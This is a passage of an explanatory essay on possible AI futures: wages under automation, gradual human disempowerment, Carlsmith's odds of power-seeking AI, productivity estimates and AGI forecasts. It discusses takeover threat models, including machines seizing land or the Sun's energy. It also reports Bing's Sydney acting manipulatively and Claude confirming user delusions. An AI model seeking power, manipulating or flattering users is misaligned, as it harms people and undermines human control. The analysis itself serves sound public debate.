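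Economists have a better argument, known as *comparative advantage*. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can bake 100 loaves or make 50 chairs, and a person can bake 2 loaves or make half a chair. In the time it takes each of them to make a chair, the robot could bake 2 loaves and the person could bake 4. So the person should bake, and trade bread for chairs at, say, 3 loaves each. Three hours of baking then gets the person 2 chairs, which would have taken four hours to make. The robot makes those chairs in 2.4 minutes and gets 6 loaves for them, when it could have baked only 4 in that time.

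The gain is real, but it doesn't stop wages from falling very low. Suppose an hour of robot time costs $1. Even at baking, where the person compares best with the robot, they make only 2 loaves an hour, which is 2% of the robot's output. An employer can get the same 2 loaves from 72 seconds of robot time for 2 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 2 cents an hour, or 16 cents for an eight-hour day. If a machine needs more than 72 seconds to explain and check each hour of the person's work, hiring them would lose money even at a wage of zero.

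Sixteen cents a day might not be enough to live on, even with robots making bread very cheaply, because land would stay scarce and machines could cover wheat fields with solar panels. If the plot that feeds one person could earn $1 a day that way, someone making 16 cents a day would have to work more than six days to rent it for one. Most working horses disappeared from farms for a similar reason, once they cost more to feed than their work was worth.

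People who own their land would be fine, provided that the machines respect ownership. Comparative advantage explains why trading beats working alone, but it doesn't address whether a machine would gain more by taking the land. A system that seized the plot would lose at most 16 cents a day in human labour and gain $1, so only the risk, the law or its own goals would hold it back.

Kornetzke thinks cooperation could last without affection, and mentions plants and fungi, which have exchanged nutrients for hundreds of millions of years. That exchange works because each partner supplies something the other can't get as easily on its own. People would likewise need to offer machines something they couldn't get as easily elsewhere. The 2% in the example is an assumption, and the ceiling of 2 cents wouldn't apply to any valuable job that only humans could do.

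### Space and sunlight

Machines could also leave Earth. Stock argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum and has no reason to compete for a wet planet. Kornetzke wonders why AI would fight more than eight billion people over one inhabited planet when nearly everything else within reach is empty.

A superintelligence would start on Earth and would have to build its first rockets and factories using Earth's materials and power. Although space holds far more matter and energy, Earth would supply most of its resources during those early years. Moving into space would not end the competition with people, because the richest resource there is the Sun, which people also need. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. A system that needed a lot of energy might surround the Sun with collectors,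 and Earth would freeze unless they let some light through.

Letting it through would be cheap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a small disc. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere that has the Sun at its centre and reaches out to Earth:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6,371 km)² / (4 × (149,600,000 km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here *R* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a system could spare Earth and keep the other 99.99999995%.

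In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight because Earth receives so little of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion, which is the same fraction. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. Likewise, a superintelligence with no interest in humans would have no reason to give up even that small share of sunlight.

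The comparison works only if the system has no interest at all in human life. Rich people spend trivial sums on things they care about slightly, and sparing humans would take so little that a very slight concern for them might be enough. A comment on the forum version of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, states this crucial condition: the superintelligences "don't care about you". Kornetzke suggests that a system devoted to knowledge would care about life on Earth, since destroying it would be like burning the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write. That gives some hope that the information in living things would survive, but such a system might be content to keep the DNA and a few specimens.

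The argument over sunlight therefore depends on training. Developers try to make AI systems care about people, and the pessimists are right only if that effort fails almost completely. If it fails only in part, a system might leave people alive on terms they would never have chosen. Sparing people would also mean giving up more than sunlight. Early on, before a system has anything in space, leaving people their farmland and power stations might mean giving up a large share of its resources.

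### Carlsmith's odds

Carlsmith's argument ends with people permanently losing power, whether or not they survive, so it doesn't depend on machines finding people unnecessary. He asked how likely this loss of power was by 2070. Each probability in the second column is conditional on the premises above it being true, and the last column gives the running product.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
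|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
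| Some of them do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing a new figure for each premise.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can understate the risk of catastrophe. People hesitate to call anything 95% certain, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a smaller answer. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People also find it hard to judge a later premise as if the earlier ones had already come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite years of warnings, for example, governments have probably been failing for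 some time, which makes the next failure more likely. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that isn't on the list, so the product is a lower bound.

Carlsmith raises these problems himself. He replies that a short list can hide steps that must all happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak confirmation, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also generally doubted that visions of the future as specific as this one usually come true, and noted that most people he discussed it with were already worried.

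Carlsmith's figures are more useful for showing where people disagree. The first premise looks much more likely in 2026 than it did in 2021, but even raising it to 100% increases the product only to about 8%. Somebody who also accepts the second premise and puts 90% on each of the next three gets 69%. The gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore comes mostly from different views about how hard it is to train systems that don't seek power and how well people will respond when early systems go wrong.

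Carlsmith finds precedents for both caution and inaction in how people respond to risk. Accidents at nuclear plants led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was sensible, and people have chosen not to clone humans. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and emissions went on causing harm for decades afterwards. Companies and governments would face a similar temptation with powerful AI, since those that used a risky system would gain an advantage over those that waited for a safe one.

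## The case that people lose control without any machine deciding it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without an AI takeover, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. An insurer replaces its clerks with AI because a rival has already done so, and a lonely man talks to a chatbot because it will talk for as long as he likes. Each choice makes sense to the person who makes it. Over decades, such choices could leave people with no real influence over the economy, the state or their own culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and might even end in extinction.

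### Why institutions serve people at all

Governments and markets serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't work without people. A government that lets its workers starve soon has no taxes and no army. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without its people.

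Bus drivers may lose every vote at city hall and still get a raise by striking, because the buses don't move without them. Once the buses drive themselves, the drivers can still vote, but a strike no longer stops service. In the gradual scenario, nearly everyone loses this kind of leverage, and their votes then count for less too, because a government can ignore them with little risk.

### The economy

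In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending on what the economy produces, and workers have earned about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people have wages to spend. If machines do the work, the money goes to whoever owns or controls the machines, and companies produce for them instead.

Competition pushes companies to hand work and decisions to AI. A firm whose managers approve every purchase will be slower than one that lets software choose the suppliers. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, while few such obligations apply to AI. The change can begin before the machines are good enough to do the work. Students who expect software to do the accounts by the time they graduate won't train as accountants, so firms find fewer accountants to hire and have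 another reason to buy the software.

Wages might rise at first. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, pay grows as machines take over more tasks, then collapses shortly before they can do all of them. This fits Amodei's point that people become more valuable when only the last 10% of a job is left to them, until machines can do that part too. So good wages in the early years would be poor evidence that people were safe.

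In the milder version, people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so food becomes expensive while entertainment costs almost nothing. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that a gradual handover ends in extinction, on top of other risks from AI. That is one person's judgement, and extinction would require the harsher version to continue until people can't feed themselves.

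### The state

Taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a state can raise this way, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Suppose ε, which measures how far people cut back on taxed work as the tax rises, is 0.5. If workers earn 60% of all income and the owners of capital earn the rest, the state can raise at most about 46% of GDP by taxing work. If workers earn 10%, it can raise less than 10%. Most of the budget would then have to come from somewhere else, probably from AI companies and their customers, and governments tend to look after the people who fund them.

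Governments also need people to carry out their orders. A police officer may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include her cousins, but family ties would not stop an armed drone. AI surveillance might let the police stop a protest before it starts. If AI systems write and interpret the laws, citizens may need another AI system to tell them which ones apply to them.

Officials could meanwhile lose the ability to take back the work they have handed to machines. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that keep moving their experts from long-term work to the latest crisis, until nobody is left who can judge the machines' recommendations. In the paper's simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The mechanism is plausible, but the timings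 follow from the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any real government.

### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most get that money from oil. With less need for taxes, their rulers have less reason to give citizens a say, and they can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

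Drago and Laine (2025) apply this idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They warn in the introduction that full automation would remove the need for "regular people" in the economy. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago argued that AGI is more like coal or oil than like the plough or the steam engine. He wrote that only very wealthy organizations can develop it and that a few of them will control it. Those organizations, and the governments that tax them, would then have little reason to invest in people.

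The record of real countries is mixed. Irwin and colleagues say most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" despite the oil, but that isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages and get free public health care, but they can't vote out the king. Saudi Arabia therefore supports the prediction about political power much better than the one about poverty, and it resembles the outcome in which people live in comfort but have no say. Venezuela shows that such comfort may not last. Its elected governments shared oil money with voters for decades, but the economy collapsed after the oil price fell in 2014. Millions of people left, while a government that had become authoritarian held on to power.

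South Korea and Taiwan are opposite cases that also support the theory. Their autocratic governments had little oil and needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think investing in those workers helped bring about democracy two generations later.

Norway is an exception. When it found its first big oilfield in 1969, it already had free elections, strong unions and an effective tax office. The state pays its oil revenue into a national fund, aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, and remains a democracy. So a country can withstand a windfall if its institutions are strong before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its nurses and teachers, and it still taxes their wages. No oil state has been able to do without nearly all its workers, so AI could strain even good institutions more than oil has. Norway's example is a reason to strengthen institutions early, and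 *The Intelligence Curse* proposes, among other remedies, bringing them closer to ordinary people as AI grows more powerful.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, habits and art of every kind. A harmful belief can spread widely, but so far it has needed living people to spread it. Members of a sect that forbids eating soon die and can no longer pass on its teaching. If AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates, a belief could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who held it.

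Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one company's AI to another's without anyone planning it. It hardly shows a culture escaping human influence, since Sydney did little harm and people shared the conversations because they found them fascinating.

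People might still enjoy a rich culture of their own. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but who have little cultural influence over the countries they live in.

### How each loss makes the next one easier

When people lose influence in one area, they may find it hard to make up for it in another. Voters can regulate companies and customers can boycott them, but companies can also influence the public and the government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Making up for one loss can also create a new weakness. If the state replaces lost wages with a public income, people can pay their bills, but they now depend on the state at a time when it depends less on them.

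An invented country can show how the steps might connect. It has ten million people and fair elections, and it raises most of its revenue by taxing wages.

- **Years 1 to 5.** Insurers replace their claims staff with AI agents, and banks and shops follow. Pay rises for the workers who remain.
- **Year 10.** Taxes on wages now bring in only a fifth of the budget, while four companies with large data centres pay half of it. Every household gets a monthly payment from the government, and most people like it.
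- **Year 15.** In a drought, farmers ask parliament to limit the water that data centres use. The four companies warn that they may move abroad. Most voters hear about the dispute from AI assistants, which also draft their letters to parliament and summarize those letters for its members. The finance minister calculates that the limit would cost the state more than all the country's farms earn, and parliament rejects it.
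- **Year 20.** The government cuts the monthly payment and people go on strike. The trains still run and tax revenue hardly changes. After a week the strikers go home.

No machine in this story disobeys anyone or seizes power. But the story assumes that the country misses every chance to change course. Parliament could have bought a large stake in the four companies in year 5, or the strikers could have blockaded the data centres.

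### What people already hand over to chatbots

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might let it make decisions in many parts of their life. Another Claude model graded the conversations. Its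 grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which isn't a very strict test on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures may be too low, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

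About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters because companies use ratings to train their models. However, the Anthropic scoring model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

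In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, so the cause is unclear.

The study shows that a small share of users hand over personal decisions and often like doing so. At the rate it found, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. But the study covers single conversations with one company's product, and it can't show whether employers or governments need people any less. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and the work they do with AI reflects their own values less faithfully, the economy could drift away from what people want well before AI replaces them.

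### Could voters and owners keep control?

While governments still need workers and taxpayers, voters could use their bargaining power to limit what AI systems may decide. But a country that gives up some of the gains from AI may fall behind one that doesn't, so Kulveit and colleagues think such limits would need international agreement.

Governments could also tax AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on AI services that each country would collect where customers use them, so even countries without data centres would get revenue. The tax would help to close the budget gap, but it would also give the state, like an oil state, a reason to protect the source of its revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it while they still have an incentive to care about their citizens.

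In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Millidge argues that owning the machines won't be enough to keep people in charge. The hope, as he describes it, is that humanity will live off the AI economy's profits while contributing little or nothing to it. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize his case, England's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital doesn't preserve power when the economy is growing quickly.

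The comparison supports only part of his conclusion. The aristocrats owned land while the new fortunes came from factories, and someone with shares in every large company would avoid that mistake. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, and many stayed rich for generations. But most people today own few shares or none, and shares keep their value only if courts and police enforce ownership.

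People can also own a company without running it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. A court would then know whom to hold responsible, but the owners might barely understand the company's decisions.

### Would people put up with it?

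In the invented country, people strike for a week and then go home, but real people might do much more. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that slows things down, such as protest and revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the highly skilled workers AI now threatens may organize better than earlier generations did. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ so much.

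Resistance could begin before the machines are capable enough to justify it. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A forecast of human disempowerment could instead lead people to prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of superintelligence disrupts society enough to change the course of AI.

Jedlička is right that the gradual scenario portrays people as too passive, but resistance doesn't always work. The machine-breakers of 1811 lost, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. If millions of professionals lose their jobs while governments still rely on human police and taxpayers, those professionals have a good chance of forcing a change. The chance is much smaller if governments automate the police first. A revolt could also turn into a war or a social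 collapse, which would stop the gradual process without leaving people better off.

### Telling it apart from ordinary delegation

People have handed work to machines for centuries, mostly without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. A sailor in that position still chooses the port and can see whether the ship has reached it. Delegation becomes disempowerment when people can no longer judge the result, or can't take the work back without giving up more than they are willing to. For a whole society, it also matters whether those in power still lose anything by ignoring everyone else.

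Some of this is measurable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws become. They also suggest watching labour's share of income, which in the United States had not collapsed when they wrote. Wages may hold up until late in the process, so a more direct test would be whether people can reverse a decision. If a city's voters choose to remove an AI system from the benefits office, for example, the council should be able to switch it off and still pay everyone on time.

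## The case that neither is coming

Plenty without work and the loss of human control both depend on machines taking over most of what people do. Sceptics doubt this will happen soon, for different reasons. Some expect AI to keep improving quickly but the economy to adopt it slowly. Others think today's methods will not reach human ability. A new model that breaks every record is evidence against the second view, but a poor guide to how soon hospitals and banks will change the way they work.

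### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came later, when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides technological change into invention, products, adoption, and changes to organizations and laws. For software that reads X-rays, a laboratory trains the model, and a company builds a product that works with a hospital's records. Radiologists then have to learn when to trust it, the hospital must decide who signs the report, and the courts must decide who is liable for a missed tumour. A better model shortens the laboratory's work but does little to speed up the courts' decisions.

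In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since begun using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reported that it had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, cites a survey in which 26% of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. Adoption was somewhat faster than for earlier technologies, but many of those workers used it only briefly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their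 figure that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

The argument is about adoption, so it isn't supported by a disappointing model or refuted by a breakthrough. That makes it hard to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor do predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite the same as acting against one's own interests, so the prediction could still hold on a strict reading.

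Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, because many of the limits on a system lie outside it, in what it may access and what the law allows. A system can't remove those limits just by improving its own design. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which Amodei believes has begun.

Slow adoption offers less protection against a takeover than against job losses. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that several AI forecasters published in 2025, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab. Even if hospitals and banks were decades behind in adopting AI, that would not change what happened in the lab.

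### Acemoglu's small number

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known estimate of a small economic effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used the formula

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving.

He started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, and assumed that using it would pay for 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of the economy. Early studies of call-centre staff and professional writers had found labour savings averaging 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 15%:

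4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

This is the gain for the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.55%, because the studies had covered fairly easy tasks and he expected smaller savings on hard ones. Acemoglu still gave that figure in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

The data behind Acemoglu's estimate are out of date, since they come from workers using AI from 2023 or earlier. Other economists have also changed the inputs. Arnon keeps the formula but puts 40% of the economy within AI's reach, and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Arnon's share differs from Acemoglu's mostly because they read a scale of how much of a task AI can do differently. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task and left those tasks out, whereas the researchers who devised the scale had used that score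 for anything from 50% to 90%. Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned other choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about as much each year as Acemoglu expected in ten.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of about 20% over ten years, by multiplying 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. But this ignores whether automating a task would be profitable, and it uses a rise in productivity where Acemoglu used a cost saving. If a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, the labour cost of each item falls by 64%. With that figure, Acemoglu's formula, which counts only tasks that would be profitable to automate, gives about 1.7%.

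None of these sums includes new products or faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, since those may be the most important ways AI could affect growth. Acemoglu told Fortune that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is near. His estimate therefore describes an economy in which AI remains a limited tool, so it can't be used as evidence that AI will remain one.

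### The last tenth of the work

Suppose a lawyer's typical case takes ten hours, nine of them spent on documents and one in court. Software then learns to do the documents instantly, but only a person may speak in court. The lawyer can now take ten times as many cases, and no further improvement in the software will raise that number. If a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the rule is

largest possible increase in output = 1 / share of the work that still needs people.

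If people still do a tenth of the work, output can rise at most tenfold, or fourfold if they do a quarter.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the whole economy using a looser version of this idea. A business can partly substitute one task for another, but even unlimited amounts of most tasks can't make up for a shortage of the rest, which they call "weak links". In their simulation, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

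The dates are uncertain because they rest on numbers that Jones and Tonetti call preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they describe as "heroic". They also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, so better machines for tasks already automated would have achieved little on their own.

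The obvious reply is that the human share needn't stay at a tenth. If it halves every two years, the ceiling doubles every two years, which allows growth of about 41% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research and finds that if the human share falls too slowly, the tasks that need people take up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine how fast research advances. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profit is.

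This reply works best for tasks that people do only because machines can't yet. It works less well for the hour in court, where the law requires a person, or for patients who will want a human nurse however good the robot is. People can change laws and get used to robots, but more research won't necessarily make them do it. Inputs other than human labor can also be bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names computing power and good data as two that could hold back AI research even if software did all the thinking.

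The argument weakens Musk's timetable more than it does the idea of plenty. Amodei puts US output per person at $75,000 a year, and a tenfold rise would bring it to $750,000. Most people would call that plenty, at least if they got a share.

### Business and jobs in 2026

If the sceptics are right, AI should be widespread by now but its economic effects should still be small. The figures for 2026 roughly fit that. The share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August. Ramp's figure is much higher, at 56%, partly because it covers Ramp's own customers.

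Large companies have moved faster, but with little visible effect on their profits. McKinsey (2026) reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The extra agents may still have been useful, because firms that had already benefited could have made larger gains without changing that share.

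Programming, where AI is strongest, is the most revealing case. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The bottleneck rule can account for the gap between coding and releases. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, releases go up by 30%. The rule doesn't explain why downloads failed to keep up. One possible reason is that users already have all the apps they want.

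The evidence on jobs is less clear. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Acemoglu, according to Digital Today, cites studies that find no clear effect on employment rates or layoffs. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) mentions a paper in which Anthropic's economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and Danish data on 25,000 employees with the same result.

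These findings can all be true. Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a company that stops hiring juniors doesn't lay anyone off. A 22-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer may work in a café instead and never appear in the unemployment figures. Some of the gap may not be due to AI, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

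The figures for 2026 are much stronger evidence against Musk's idea that money could soon be pointless than against gradual disempowerment, because wages may hold up until late in that process.

### Can today's methods reach human ability?

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to it. He has long argued that text contains too little about the physical world. A child who has watched cups fall can predict that an unsupported plate will fall too. LeCun wants AI to learn similarly from video and other sensory data, and he has co-founded a company to build such systems.

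Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks these models work well on problems like the ones in their training data but fail unpredictably on others, so they need to be combined with software that follows explicit rules. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

Test results have weakened the sceptics' case considerably. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small, game-like worlds without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. This tests something close to the weakness Marcus describes. People can solve all of these worlds. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI system scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, on the setup the foundation uses to compare models fairly.

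AI systems also improved quickly on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research company Epoch AI, contrary to any expectation that progress would stall. The best system solved about 5% of the hardest tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version 14 months later.

A sceptic can still say that passing a test isn't the same as doing a job. The best model's score on AutomationBench, only 54% by its maker's own figures, gives some support to that. Success on a mathematics test also doesn't answer LeCun's point about the physical world. But AI companies aren't committed to any one method, and they already train their models on images and by trial and error as well as on text. Even if LeCun is right that predicting text is not enough, somebody could add what is missing, and human-level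 AI could still arrive soon. Neither he nor Marcus thinks human-level AI is impossible.

### Forecasts of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The median expert gave 2050 as the year for AGI, and the median superforecaster 2047.

These dates depend on a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is roughly 40%. So the typical expert sounds more sceptical than Musk, but still thinks AGI has a fair chance of arriving within the working lives of today's students.

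Experts may also be too slow to revise their forecasts. In another 2026 publication, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute noted that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system, using a different definition of general AI. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect general AI soon may be keener to answer this one.

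### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Other sceptics ask why the question gets so much attention. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observes that the loudest warnings come from people building the thing they warn about. He argues that these warnings let companies pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation, while the public hears less about the Amazon warehouse worker whose every movement an algorithm monitors. He also thinks the warnings echo science fiction. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make the related complaint that optimists treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve flawed human institutions and leave only progress.

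O'Sullivan gives a good reason to be suspicious of what AI companies ask for. But a company can profit from a warning that is true, as smoke alarm makers do. Some people have also lost money by giving warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

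Messer, an entrepreneur, takes the suspicion further. He claims that people who predicted mass unemployment switched to predicting extinction in late 2023, after it failed to appear. The dates don't fit, since Omohundro published his argument in 2008 and Bostrom's book came out in 2014. Messer also expects AI to bring "the most magical age in human history", and he co-founded a company that sells AI to businesses, so the same suspicion would apply to him.

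### People as the greater danger

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) thinks people using AI to hurt other people are a much greater danger than AI acting on its own. He doesn't fear extinction because he believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AI systems to help them fight back. The first reason conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and Franzen, a journalist, offers it as a personal belief. The second is stronger, as long as the helpful systems are about as capable as the hostile one and don't share its flaws.

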